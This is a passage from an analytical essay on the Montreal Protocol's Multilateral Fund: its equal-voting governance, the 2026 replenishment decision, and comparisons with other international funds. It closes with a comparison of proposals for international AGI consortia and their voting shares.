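However, DeSombre rejects the common view that the substitutes were ready when governments signed the treaty. DuPont, the American chemical company, had given up most of its research on them in the early 1980s and resumed it in 1986, once international controls looked likely. Many of the first substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. The United States then taxed CFCs, at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and $5.35 by 1995, which made the alternatives competitive. By the time recipients had to freeze their CFC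 consumption in 1999, companies in donor countries had spent more than a decade developing the replacements, and recipients benefited from this whether or not they had a grant.

The small number of countries making the chemicals also helped. Tieszen reproduces the Fund's list of the 25 countries that had received more than $10 million. Only seven of them had projects to end production, and China and India accounted for 89 per cent of the tonnage. Once those plants closed, other recipients had few places left to buy CFCs, however weak their own enforcement was. By July 2009, China had received $851 million, about a third of all the Fund's money, for 59 per cent of the tonnes on the list. That is about $3.30 per kilogram, compared with nearly $10 for everyone else. The second figure overstates the price of removing chemicals because it includes spending on training and offices and leaves out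 the tonnes of the smallest recipients.

Most small countries comply through their national ozone offices, since they import all the controlled substances they use. An office with a working licence system can lower the country's import quota, as Saint Vincent's did. By July 2026, 124 recipients had reported that they license HFC trade. Mali's licence system was not fully working in the baseline years and the country could not afford a survey, so it later had no reliable record of what it had imported.

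The Fund paid for many of the offices and for the plant closures, so neither is entirely a rival explanation for compliance. The substitutes are a rival explanation, because donors' own rules and taxes did most to create them. The Fund very probably raised compliance, most clearly where it closed factories and paid for people to count and license imports. It is much less certain how many recipients would have missed their deadlines without the Fund. Their HCFC consumption was so far below the limit that market prices must have helped reduce it.

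### How far the case is peculiar to ozone

DeSombre's subtitle describes the treaty as "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular". She admired its design, especially the rule that lets the parties tighten deadlines without a new round of ratification. But she thought that several features of the ozone problem made success more likely than it would be elsewhere:

- The chemicals were limited in number, mostly man-made and used in identifiable industries.
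- The countries that worried most about the ozone layer had also done most of the damage, so they were willing to regulate their own companies.
- Some of the companies that made CFCs also invented the replacements, and American ones preferred a global rule to strict rules at home alone.
- Scientists could settle the main uncertainties fairly quickly.

This was not all luck, since by her own account the prospect of regulation restarted the search for substitutes. A treaty can therefore create some of the conditions for its own success, but only if a replacement is possible and somebody can profit from selling it.

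HFCs, which the parties added to the treaty sixteen years after she made her argument, provide a partial test of it. They warm the climate, and climate change was her main example of a problem less suited to this approach, yet recipients have mostly met the first limit. HFCs share the industrial features on her list, since they are man-made gases with known uses, and the same ozone offices control them. The early result suggests that those features matter more than whether a gas damages the ozone layer or the climate. The test is weak, however, because recipients have so far only had to freeze their consumption.

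She also warned that combining long grace periods with compensation is risky, because a country can expand production during the grace period and then ask for more money to stop. In 1996 China applied for a grant to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The Executive Committee closed this loophole by requiring countries to show that their total consumption of the chemical would fall, and it refused to pay for plants built after a cut-off date in 1995.

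### What equal votes may have added

No comparison within the Protocol can separate the effect of parity from that of the money, because the 1990 bargain created both. Let *m* be the effect that grants would have had on compliance under a board controlled by donors, and *v* the extra effect of giving recipients equal votes. Even a perfect study of the Fund would measure only

*m* + *v*

If the Fund raised compliance, the sum is positive, but *v* could still be zero.

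DeSombre thinks the double majority helped convince donors and recipients that neither group could make decisions alone. This plausibly explains why both trusted the Fund, but she does not test it, and trust would only partly explain why a country complied with a deadline.

The strict rules that recipients accepted are somewhat better evidence. At its third meeting, the Executive Committee rejected all the agencies' work programmes because they were confusing and overlapping. It later stopped paying for new plants, although this hurt recipients that wanted to expand. Recipients could have blocked the new rules, but as with the price ceilings, they may have accepted them because their own group had helped to write them, or only because they compete for the same budget.

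North Korea is the opposite case. It still belonged to a group with half the votes on the Executive Committee, but it had no grants and fell out of compliance. One isolated country is weak evidence, but its case suggests that equal votes cannot replace grants where a government lacks the means to comply.

Because seats rotate, researchers could also test whether countries comply better while they sit on the Executive Committee than before or after. None of the seven recipients that held seats in 2026 had an open breach before the Implementation Committee in July, but most recipients without seats had none either. Such a study would measure the effect of holding a seat, not the effect of parity, which gives recipients as a group equal votes with donors, whichever countries hold the seats.

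Equal voting may also have raised compliance by making the Fund's terms more generous. Recipients used their votes to keep the Fund paying grants instead of making loans, and grants may have helped countries comply. On this account, a donor-controlled board that voluntarily offered the same terms could have achieved as much.

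## The 2026 decision on how much money the Fund gets

The Executive Committee can spend only what the Meeting of the Parties gives it. On 7 November 2026, after a week of talks in Kigali, the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million of this is new contributions and $335 million is unspent money carried over. The budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, and the parties' own experts had estimated that recipients would need well over $1 billion for 2027 to 2029.

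A contested budget passes only with a majority of donors and a majority of recipients, so recipients could have rejected the $695 million, but they had no way to make donors offer more.

### From an estimate to a bill

A replenishment takes about a year. In Nairobi in November 2025, the parties agreed on the terms of a study by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which depends on more than 150 volunteer experts. The Ozone Secretariat's *MOP37* recounts that the parties wanted the panel to consult widely and share the details of its calculations. The panel published its estimate the following May in its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026).

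In July the parties' working group questioned the experts in Bangkok. A contact group, which negotiates outside the main session, then drew up a list of further calculations for the experts to make before the Kigali meeting. The contact group had two chairs, one from a donor, the Netherlands, and one from a recipient, the Maldives. On the last afternoon, donors and recipients consulted separately before the group settled the list.

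Once the parties have agreed on a total, each donor owes a share of the new money. UNEP, as Treasurer, calculates the shares by adjusting the scale that UN members use for the UN's own budget. Leaving aside the cap on the largest donor,

donor's bill = new contributions × (donor's UN share ÷ all donors' UN shares)

If the donors together pay 70 per cent of the UN's budget, a donor that pays 2 per cent of it would owe the Fund 2/70 of $360 million, or about $10.3 million over three years. Under the 25 per cent cap that the parties adopted in 1990, no country would owe more than $90 million, or $30 million a year. In the Fund's first budget, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union together owed half.

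Many donors pay in their own currency at a fixed exchange rate, which the parties set in advance by averaging past rates. This makes payment easier, but the Fund may receive more or less than the agreed sum in dollars. If the fixed rate is 0.90 euros to the dollar, a donor that owes $10 million pays €9 million. If the euro has fallen to one dollar by the time the donor pays, the Fund gets $9 million.

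### What the experts thought recipients needed

The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026), a note for delegates to the Kigali meeting, gives the panel's May figures, in millions of dollars:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ending HCFCs | 451 | 573 |
| Reducing HFCs | 702–781 | 970–1,053 |
| National ozone offices and other standing costs | 129 | 129 |
| Total | 1,282–1,361 | 1,672–1,755 |

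More than half of the gap between the lowest and highest totals comes from when the Fund pays for HFC work. It pays early in the high estimate and spreads the payments out in the low one. Most of the rest comes from the price of HCFC projects. The low estimate is based on what manufacturers' conversions have cost in the past, and the high estimate is based on the Committee's price ceilings.

In Bangkok, donors objected to the panel's method. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted the panel to start from what countries actually consume, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. The panel had started from countries' baselines, as its terms of reference required. The two methods can give very different estimates. A country with an HCFC baseline of 1,000 tonnes was allowed to consume up to 325 tonnes in 2025. If it had already cut its use to 200 tonnes, an estimate based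 on the limit would include money to remove 125 tonnes that nobody was using.

Several parties opposed using the latest consumption figures, and they had a fair case for HCFCs. Recipients' combined use had been far below the old limit, but the limit halved in 2025, so recipients as a group had to cut further to stay within it. The donors' objection was stronger for HFCs, since most recipients need to be only 10 per cent below their baseline by 2029 and many may already be. The panel also conceded that it had been optimistic in assuming that all 19 recipients still outside the HFC amendment would ratify it.

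Recipients also had complaints. Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon wanted the budget to match the panel's estimate. Others pointed to costs the panel had left out, such as collecting and destroying old coolant. Cuba and several island states said that a country using very little coolant still has to train technicians and run a licence system, so its costs do not shrink with its consumption.

Cuba proposed that the parties ask the Committee to consider these needs when it reviews its HFC funding rules in 2028. Grenada, Bahrain and Lesotho supported the proposal, and Mexico sympathised with it. The European Union, Canada and the United States did not want to use the panel's report to make requests of the Committee, and the working group dropped the item.

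The contact group's list gave something to both sides. The panel was to use past costs, as donors had asked, but also add a high estimate for small consumers and another for managing used coolant. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the MLF replenishment*, the panel also had to consider how much extra money small countries could absorb.

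The range given in Kigali was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion. KT Press, a Rwandan news site, attributes it to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, while allAfrica attributes it to the panel. The panel is more likely to be the source, because both figures are only about 4 per cent below those in its May estimate. The agency itself recommended a budget comparable to the previous $965 million, well short of the estimated need.

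The parties agreed on a budget equal to 57 per cent of the low estimate and 41 per cent of the high one. The dispute over method had changed the estimate by only a few per cent, so it cannot explain why the budget was so far below the range.

### How large the cut was

The two budgets are easier to compare with the leftover money taken out.

| | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| New contributions | About $480 million | $360 million |
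| Carry-over | About $480 million | $335 million |
| Total | $965 million | $695 million |

The figures for 2024 to 2026 are approximate because they rely on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's statement that about half of that budget was left over. On this basis, donors reduced their new contributions by about a quarter, slightly less than the 28 per cent fall in the total. Donors had promised only part of the record 2023 budget of nearly a billion dollars as new money.

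The Fund's actual spending may not fall. If the $335 million is all that remains of the $965 million, the Committee will have committed about $630 million over three years, and the new budget is a tenth larger than that. The $335 million is partly a forecast, because the parties set it before the Committee's last meeting of 2026.

Even so, the new budget will probably be tight. Recipients have to end nearly all HCFC use by 2030, so the panel expected 90 per cent of the remaining money for national HCFC plans to be needed in these three years. In its low estimate from May, HCFCs and standing costs came to $580 million. That would leave $115 million of the $695 million for HFCs, about a sixth of the lowest figure the panel gave for them. The Committee could fund HCFC work more slowly or find cheaper projects, but some of the HFC money is already committed to plans it has approved.

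The Ozone Secretariat described the package as ensuring "continued and adequate support", though the Secretariat works for the governments that had just agreed on it. allAfrica reports that Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, had asked the parties for an "ambitious replenishment", but the result hardly seems ambitious.

### Why the money was left over

The pandemic explains most of the carry-over into 2024, but much less of the carry-over into 2027. A more likely cause of the later one is the Committee's long negotiation over the HFC rules. According to the Multilateral Fund, the Committee agreed on price ceilings for factories at its December 2024 meeting, when almost a third of the budget period had passed. Companies then still had to prepare projects, and the agencies had to submit them.

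The Fund's safeguards also slow spending, because a country that misses a limit or reports late waits longer for its next instalment, which may then fall under the next budget. The contact group discussed some countries' cancelled HCFC plans as a source of uncertainty in the new estimate.

Donors had a simpler explanation, that the last budget had been too big. Australia and the United States said in Bangkok that it had far exceeded recipients' needs, and New Zealand complained that overestimates lead to large rollovers. The leftover money alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the accounts look the same whether a factory never needed the money or its owner still needs it but has waited two years for the Committee to set a price.

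Delay on the Committee can thus lower the new contributions that donors have to make. For a given total budget, every dollar the Committee leaves unspent saves them a dollar. Any four of the seven donors on the Committee can hold up a project or a funding rule, so donors have a reason and the means to let spending lag. Nothing in the record shows that they did this on purpose, and recipients also withheld agreement on the HFC rules while they bargained for better terms. But the delay reduced what donors had to contribute, while recipients got their money late.

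### The United States

The United States was more critical in 2026 than it had been at the previous replenishment. Soon after the parties agreed on $965 million in 2023, the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates convened a climate summit at which governments reaffirmed that commitment, according to NS Energy's *US, China, and UAE convene summit to accelerate actions to cut methane*. In July 2026 the American delegation accused the panel of "costing out scenarios that are maximalist".

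The United States sat on the Committee in all three years of the budget it later criticised, so it knew in detail how slowly the money was moving. In November 2025 it forecast that the Committee would approve little more than half of the $965 million, but on the figures above, the share was closer to two-thirds.

The United States supported the budget in 2023 but disagreed about who should receive the money. At about that time it proposed reclassifying China as a developed country, which would have given China earlier deadlines and ended its access to the Fund. China kept its status and sat on the Committee as a recipient in 2025.

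In 2026 Canada, Japan and the European Union demanded realistic estimates, as the United States did, and Norway and Britain questioned the panel's assumptions. Money was also short for other work under the treaty. In Kigali the parties agreed to try cutting the working group's 2027 meeting from five days to four, and to hold their presiding officers' meetings in English only. The smaller budget may therefore be due as much to general thrift as to any one government's view of the Fund.

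### When a donor does not pay

The 1990 bargain replaced gifts with assessed shares but gave the Fund no power to collect them. In Bangkok the European Union cited Article 10 of the treaty, which in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's paraphrase "encourages" donors to contribute. That word implies less obligation than an assessment does, but it is closer to how the system works in practice.

Late payment is common in the separate, much smaller trust fund that pays for the Ozone Secretariat and the treaty's meetings, and the Secretariat plans for it. When it projected the trust fund's cash for the end of 2026, it assumed that 70, 75 or 80 per cent of contributions would arrive. It also warned that on current trends the cash would fall below the required reserve by 2031. These figures do not measure arrears in the Multilateral Fund, where the sums and the payers differ, but they show that assessed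 contributions are not guaranteed to arrive on time.

If donors fall behind on their payments, the Committee has less cash than it budgeted, and recipients' equal votes on the Committee do not help them get the rest. Recipients are treated more firmly when they miss a target, because the Committee can withhold their next instalment. North Korea, the one country whose trading rights the parties have suspended, was a recipient.

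### Do donors keep control through the money?

The political scientists Erin Graham and Alexandria Serdaru argued in *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* (2020) that donors who give up votes in an international fund keep control through its funding rules. A government that cannot outvote recipients may still decide, for example, whether to pay or what its money is for. On this argument, donors who accept equal votes give up less control than they seem to.

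The Fund's formal rules fit the argument badly. Donors owe assessed shares, and the Committee divides the pooled payments. Even direct aid counts towards a donor's share only if the Committee agrees.

Donors kept their veto over how much money the Fund gets, which they can use every three years. In Kigali, either group could have refused a deal, but a refusal would have hurt recipients sooner. If recipients had rejected the offer, the Fund would have been left with the $335 million it already held, at least until the parties agreed on something else. Accepting it roughly doubled that sum. If donors had rejected a larger figure, they would have saved money but faced a public quarrel and slower cuts in the chemicals.

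So the argument holds for the amount of money, but much less for how the Fund uses it. The parties set one total in Kigali, and the Committee, where donors and recipients have equal votes, will decide which countries and projects to pay for. Donors have never managed to turn the grants for compliance into loans, although they control the budget that funds them. A small budget influences the choice of projects indirectly, since a Committee short of money will favour cheap ones.

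Recipients had the same votes in 2023 and received $270 million more, so the votes cannot explain the decrease in 2026. Either donors had become less willing to pay or there was less left to pay for, and probably both.

If the money runs out before the HCFC deadline, a recipient could still invoke the 1990 clause for countries that cannot comply because donors have given too little. The panel's estimate would be useful evidence, but donors could answer that recipients had agreed to the budget.

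## Equal seats in other international funds

Recipients got money, deadlines and equal votes under the Montreal Protocol, so it is hard to tell what the votes achieved. Four other funds outside that treaty give recipients equal seats, or once gave them an equal share of the votes. The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) finances farming in poor countries, and the Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for projects under several environmental treaties. The Climate Investment Funds (CIFs) and the Green Climate Fund (GCF) help developing countries cut emissions and prepare for a warmer climate. If equal representation were enough to produce the ozone results, some of these funds should have produced similar results.

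### IFAD's 600 votes for each group

IFAD opened in 1977 and was one of the models that UNEP compared in 1990. It had three groups of members: industrial states, oil exporters and other developing countries. Each group held 600 of the 1,800 votes and a third of the seats on the Executive Board, according to IFAD's *Voting Rights of Member States and Membership of the Executive Board* (2005). Because the oil exporters were both contributors and developing countries, contributors and developing countries each held two-thirds of the votes.

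Payments affected only how votes were divided within each group. The industrial states shared 105 of their 600 votes equally and divided the other 495 in proportion to what each had paid. If a state raised its share of the group's payments from a tenth to a fifth, it gained 49.5 votes from the other industrial states. The oil exporters had a similar formula, while the other developing countries shared their 600 votes equally.

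In 1995 the members agreed to link votes to contributions for all members, starting in 1997. Contributions to IFAD are voluntary, so the members wanted to give every country an incentive to pay more. The paper notes that many UN agencies do not need such an incentive, because their members must pay. Every country now gets the same number of membership votes and can earn more votes by contributing. IFAD creates 100 new votes for every $158 million in new contributions. As a safeguard, the third group always receives at least a third of all votes as membership votes.

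| Share of IFAD's votes | Before 1997 | May 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial states | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Oil exporters | 33.3% | 17.1% |
| Other developing countries | 33.3% | 37.9% |

The industrial states' share grew mostly because the oil exporters' share shrank, and the poorer countries' share also rose a little. The oil exporters and poorer countries together still held 55 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for developing countries in the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries.

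The incentive does not seem to have worked on the oil exporters. The new formula gave them 21.5 per cent of the original 1,800 votes. They could have kept that share by paying more, but it shrank over the next three rounds of contributions. IFAD's Executive Board took every decision by consensus in its first 28 years, so a few extra votes may not have seemed worth much.

### The GEF counts countries and contributions

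The Global Environment Facility (GEF) began as a World Bank pilot programme. Developing countries called for more democratic decision-making, and in 1994 governments restructured the GEF to replace the Bank's voting system (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 16–20 December 2024*, 2024). The founding text that the GEF put to its members for amendment gives developing countries 16 of the 32 Council seats, developed countries 14, and central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union the other two (Global Environment Facility, 2023).

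These seats do not determine the result of a contested vote. If consensus fails, a proposal needs the support of 60 per cent of all participating countries, and those countries must together have paid 60 per cent of all contributions. Each Council member casts the votes of the countries it represents and may split them.

The Global Environment Facility has 186 participants, so a proposal needs the support of at least 112. Suppose 150 countries that have paid 35 per cent of all contributions want to spend more on protecting farmland from erosion. They make up over 80 per cent of participants, but their proposal fails because their share of contributions is too small. It would pass if a single donor that had paid 30 per cent switched to supporting it.

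No donor has that much weight on the ozone Committee. In 2026 its seven recipients could have passed a decision with the support of Australia, Austria, Belgium and Kazakhstan, even if France, Japan and the United States had all objected. At the GEF, three donors that had together contributed more than 40 per cent of the money could block any proposal.

Both systems give recipients a veto. Any 75 countries can block a decision at the GEF, and an abstention in effect counts as a no because the threshold is a share of all participants. Donors therefore cannot take control by paying more. Compared with parity, weighting votes by contributions mainly shifts power from small donors to large ones. The GEF counts everything a country has ever paid, so a donor that stops contributing keeps the weight from its past contributions.

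A formal vote also takes time. Under the Global Environment Facility's *Rules of Procedure for the GEF Council* (2024), members receive the text of a motion at one Council meeting and cannot vote on it until the next. The Council normally meets every June and December, so opponents have about six months to negotiate.

### Equal seats without a vote at the CIFs

The Climate Investment Funds (CIFs) pay for clean energy, forest protection and climate resilience through the World Bank and other development banks. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of decision-making members on the main committee, and each group provides a co-chair. The committee decides by consensus. If a member blocks a proposal, the committee must postpone, change or drop it.

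Under this rule, a group with one seat has the same formal power to block a proposal as a group with half the seats. Equal numbers still affect the discussion, since a donor looking for support has to persuade more recipients. But the main formal benefit of parity is that it stops either group from outvoting the other, which cannot happen anyway where nobody can call a vote.

As at the ozone Fund, a failed proposal releases no money, which usually hurts recipients more than donors.

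### The GCF's four-fifths rule

The Green Climate Fund, created in 2010 under the UN climate treaty, has a Board with twelve seats for developed countries and twelve for developing countries. Its founding document required the Board to decide by consensus and to write a procedure for cases where consensus failed. The Fund's *Decision-Making Procedure for the Board in the Absence of Consensus* (2015) shows that members had asked for options by early 2015. The Board did not adopt a procedure until July 2019.

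In the meantime, any member could stop a project. In 2017 Britain refused to support grants for rural development in Argentina and Paraguay. The following year the American member blocked a Chinese project, although his country had failed to pay $2 billion it had pledged, according to Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects*. A Board meeting broke down in 2018. Three months later, however, members approved more than $1 billion of projects in four days, according to Devex's *In Bahrain, UN Green Climate Fund board meeting shows a house back*.

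The voting rule that the Green Climate Fund (GCF) adopted in 2019 requires the support of four-fifths of the members present and voting, and a proposal fails if four or more members from the same group vote against it. When all 24 members vote, a proposal needs 20 votes, so any five members can block it. A third of one group can block a decision by itself at the GCF, while on the ozone Committee it takes more than half.

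The group veto works differently when members abstain. Suppose all twelve developing countries vote yes, three developed countries vote no and the other nine abstain. If abstentions do not count as votes, as is usual, the proposal has twelve of fifteen votes, exactly four-fifths, and only three objections from developed countries, so it passes without any donor's support. On the ozone Committee it would fail, because a majority of the donors voting must be in favour.

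The GCF also settled who decides when efforts at consensus have been exhausted, which the ozone Committee's terms of reference leave open. The Board's two co-chairs decide jointly, and four-fifths of the members must confirm their decision if anyone objects. The Board still needs consensus to change the voting procedure, move the headquarters or let contributors restrict their money to particular regions or sectors.

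Recipients disagreed about the rule. Some of the countries most exposed to climate change sided with donors because they wanted money to move faster. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran held out longest, fearing that votes could harm developing countries. The original proposal required a two-thirds majority, so the hold-outs or their allies may have secured the higher threshold. Money also helped produce the agreement. *Green Fund Board agrees on procedure for decision-making* (Bose, 2019) cites unnamed sources who said that developed countries had made the rule a condition for new contributions.

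### The GCF's dispute over new contributors in 2026

The Board met in Dushanbe from 29 June to 2 July 2026 to start arranging contributions for 2028 to 2031. The most detailed account is Chatterjee's *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles* (2026). She writes for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, but she reports speeches from both groups.

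The United States, the GCF's largest contributor, had left in January, and Britain had halved its latest pledge. Under the draft plan before the Board, the fund would seek money from more kinds of contributors, accept guarantees as well as cash, and relax the limits on borrowing. France's member pointed out that two-thirds of the resources came from five countries, which made further payments hard to justify to taxpayers. Japan's member wanted terms that would attract companies and philanthropic organisations.

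Developing countries replied that rich states had a legal duty to pay and could not pass it on to others. The Maldivian member said new sources should complement rich states' contributions, not replace them. The Saudi member objected to a passage about considering new funders' priorities, which he saw as disguised earmarking. The Pakistani member wanted to ensure that private contributors had no say in governance. The Gambian member was more willing to "expand the menu" of contributions if the Board protected cheap finance for the poorest countries.

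After the first day, a small group from both sides removed the disputed annex, leaving a mostly procedural decision. The argument became bitter when the revised text returned to the Board on 2 July. France's member listed what he had given up, including carbon credits, international levies and a wider group of contributors. Germany's member said that rejecting new funding sources would make poor countries poorer. Pakistan's member accused her of trying to divide and rule, and Ghana's member complained of intimidation.

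Donors were trying to change the terms on which money arrived. Graham and Serdaru expect donors to seek control over such terms when they lack a majority. Recipients used their seats to remove those terms from the replenishment decision, but this only delayed the change. In October the Board adopted its first rules for accepting money from contributors other than states, according to *Prawie 2 mld dolarów na projekty klimatyczne*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita that cites Reuters.

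Recipients could not make the traditional donors pay. In November the Green Climate Fund (2026) announced its first pledge for the new period, from Solomon Islands, a small island state and one of the countries the fund is supposed to help.

### What the ozone Fund has that the others lack

| | What the money is for | Recipients' treaty duties | Donors' payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone Fund | Ending or reducing listed chemicals | Limits with dates | Assessed shares |
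| IFAD | Farming and rural development | None tied to the grants or loans | Voluntary |
| GEF | Five broad environmental fields | Differ from treaty to treaty | Voluntary pledges |
| CIFs | Clean energy, forests, climate resilience | None of their own | Voluntary pledges |
| GCF | Cutting emissions and adapting to climate change | Governments set their own climate targets | Voluntary pledges |

The ozone Fund's mandate is far more precise than the others'. The Committee knows how many kilograms of a gas a factory will stop using, so it can compare the cost per kilogram with a ceiling. The GEF also pays "agreed incremental costs", but for work on forests, fisheries and mercury, and its Council has no common unit for comparing what a forest project and a fishery project achieve for the money.

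The need is also much larger elsewhere. The Kigali budget covered 41 to 57 per cent of what experts thought recipients required over three years. UNEP estimates that developing countries will need $305 billion a year by 2035 just to adapt to climate change, according to Asianet Newsable's *Canada, UK Outline Climate Funding Plans as COP31 Talks Expose Divide*. International public finance for adaptation was at most $31.7 billion in 2024, about a tenth of that amount. A fund that can meet only a small part of the need has to choose among recipients, and this divides them regardless of how many votes they have.

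Binding limits make the ozone Fund's grants easier to judge, because its members can see whether a country met its deadline. A GCF project may do a great deal of good, but members have no treaty limit to measure it against. The GEF is a partial exception, because its treaties on mercury and persistent pollutants require countries to give up particular chemicals, though the biodiversity treaty leaves governments more freedom.

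Climate Home News compares how quickly the funds paid out. Joe Thwaites of the World Resources Institute, a research group, calculated the share of approved money each fund had disbursed in its first four years.

| Fund | Share paid out in the first four years |
|---|---|
| GCF | 10% |
| CIFs | 17% |
| GEF | 26% |
| Adaptation Fund | 42% |

The GEF, with its contribution-weighted vote, paid out faster than the two funds with equal seats. But the Adaptation Fund, another climate fund, was the fastest, and developing countries hold most of its board seats. Equal votes are therefore a poor explanation for slow payment. Thwaites partly blamed partner organisations. The World Bank, for example, took three and a half years after accreditation to sign project deals with the GCF.

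By November 2026 the GCF had committed $22 billion and paid out $7.4 billion, about a third, according to ECO's *Sem o maior financiador, maior fundo climático veio à COP “mostrar resultados”* (2026). Many projects receive their money in stages, so part of the gap is deliberate. The ozone Fund has also had trouble spending its budget, and carried over $335 million in Kigali.

None of these funds has a fully steady income. In June 2026, the Global Environment Facility announced its latest budget of $3.9 billion (*GEF approves $232.5 million in new projects and endorses $3.9 billion replenishment*, 2026). Donors had so far confirmed $3.3 billion of it, according to Inter Press Service. For the first time, countries could add pledges throughout the budget period. The head of the Green Climate Fund said in July that contributions to several other funds were well below earlier levels.

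The GCF still approved more than $3 billion in both 2025 and 2026. The 2026 figure owes much to an accounting change, in which the Board agreed to hold smaller reserves against loans and guarantees. This released $4.3 billion and brought the money available for 2026 and 2027 to $5.65 billion, according to Sada El-Balad's *أكبر صندوق تمويل مناخي في العالم يفرج عن 4.3 مليار دولار*, an Arabic summary of a Bloomberg article. Without the change, the GCF would have had $1.35 billion for the two years, less than it approved at its October meeting alone.

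Lee (2026), in *Korea-based Green Climate Fund says recent U.S. withdrawal won't affect operations*, reports that the United States quit the GCF's Board in January 2026 and that its treasury secretary called the GCF "radical". Yet the United States kept its seat on the ozone Committee that year. Both bodies give donors half the seats, so parity cannot explain why it left one and stayed in the other. The ozone treaty's narrower aims and its benefits for American chemical companies are more likely reasons.

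Equal seats have not secured the same terms for recipients either. Recipients at the ozone Fund kept grants as the rule, whereas loans and guarantees make up about 40 per cent of the GCF's portfolio. Bose reports that Liberia's member recalled a project in 2018 that had asked for a $9.8 million grant. Developed countries questioned why it should be a grant, and the Board approved only $2 million. The GCF could lend from early on, so its recipients, unlike those at the ozone Fund, had no default of grants to defend.

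Equal seats alone therefore do not produce the results achieved on ozone. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether equal seats are necessary, because the funds differ in so many other ways. The GEF, which weights votes by contributions, offers a partial test. It helped pay to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals in formerly communist countries that could not claim from the ozone Fund. Those countries eventually gave up CFCs. They were late, but they also had earlier deadlines and collapsing economies. Their case suggests that treaty limits and money can work without equal votes, though perhaps less smoothly.

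### Should each problem have its own fund?

The ozone Fund's supporters could draw a different lesson, that a fund works best when it serves a single treaty. Its staff learn one set of industries, and its committee can build up detailed rules. Ozone projects also do not have to compete with forests or fisheries for money, as they would have if donors had put the ozone money inside the World Bank's broader facility in 1990.

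Critics of dedicated funds object to the cost of running so many of them. Each has its own secretariat, board and application rules, and a small government may have to learn several sets of rules for one project. Britain's member told the GCF's Board in 2026 that the next replenishment should reduce fragmentation among climate funds. One large donor raised a similar objection in 1990, when it accepted the ozone Fund only on condition that the Fund create no new bureaucracy.

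Governments have often sided with the critics since then, making the GEF part of the financial arrangements for the mercury treaty and the agreement on biodiversity in the high seas. A shared fund can start work sooner because it already has staff, auditors and partner agencies. It can also pay for projects that serve two treaties at once, such as protecting a forest that stores carbon and shelters rare species.

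The argument for a dedicated fund is strongest when the problem is narrow. The GCF deals only with climate change, but that covers power stations, farms, flood walls and hospitals, so it has many of the difficulties of a general fund. A dedicated fund may also lack money. During the Dushanbe dispute, Gambia's member pointed out that the Least Developed Countries Fund, which exists to help the poorest states with climate change, was short of resources.

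## What AGI consortium proposals offer non-members, and who decides

The funds described so far mostly pay for projects. An AGI consortium could also reward other countries' restraint with access to its AI systems, a share of its profits, and promises about how its members will use their power.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would leave the work to companies whose shares people and governments anywhere can buy. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo on an Oxford research group's website, urges mid-sized AI powers to build frontier models together. The most concrete plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026),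 from the research organisation Forethought. Its model is Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built a global satellite network.

In August 2025, Bostrom knew of no frontier AI project run by an international organisation. It is less clear whether governments are negotiating one, but in July Finke (2026) wrote in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that efforts towards an international agreement were still in "very early stages".

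| | Benefit | Restraint asked | Who decides | Remedy if the benefit stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Equity, paid access to AI, trade and security promises for non-members in good standing | No large training runs without permission | Shareholders; the United States has 52% | None for non-members |
| MAGIC | An equitable share, for signatories only | No advanced AI outside the consortium | Not specified | Not specified |
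| Oxford blueprint | Guaranteed access to joint models, for members | None | Not specified | Not specified |
| Bostrom | Profits and votes for anyone who buys shares | None in the basic model | Shareholders, within the host government's rules | Courts, treaties, seizure of local data centres |

### A project with a 52 per cent shareholder

Forethought's proposed "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but Forethought leaves it out to make China more likely to join. China is not a founder either, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. Both could buy shares later, Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei".

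Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the individual calculations used to train a model. A member could exceed it with the project's approval if inspectors can verify that the new model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project would contract its work out to one or more companies.

Votes follow equity, meaning each holder's share in the ownership of the project.

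| Holder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| On sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, and the United States holds 52 per cent of the vote, so it could make them alone and nothing could pass without it. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether to amend the treaty, need two-thirds. The nine founders together hold 67 per cent, so if they agreed they could pass a major decision even if everyone else opposed it.

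The United States could have even more power, because companies and individuals get no votes with their shares. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares were left out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, enough for a major decision without any other country. In Forethought's summary of the plan, a major decision also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so the United States would always need five others. The draft treaty omits that condition, so the other founders' influence would depend on who had bought the shares.

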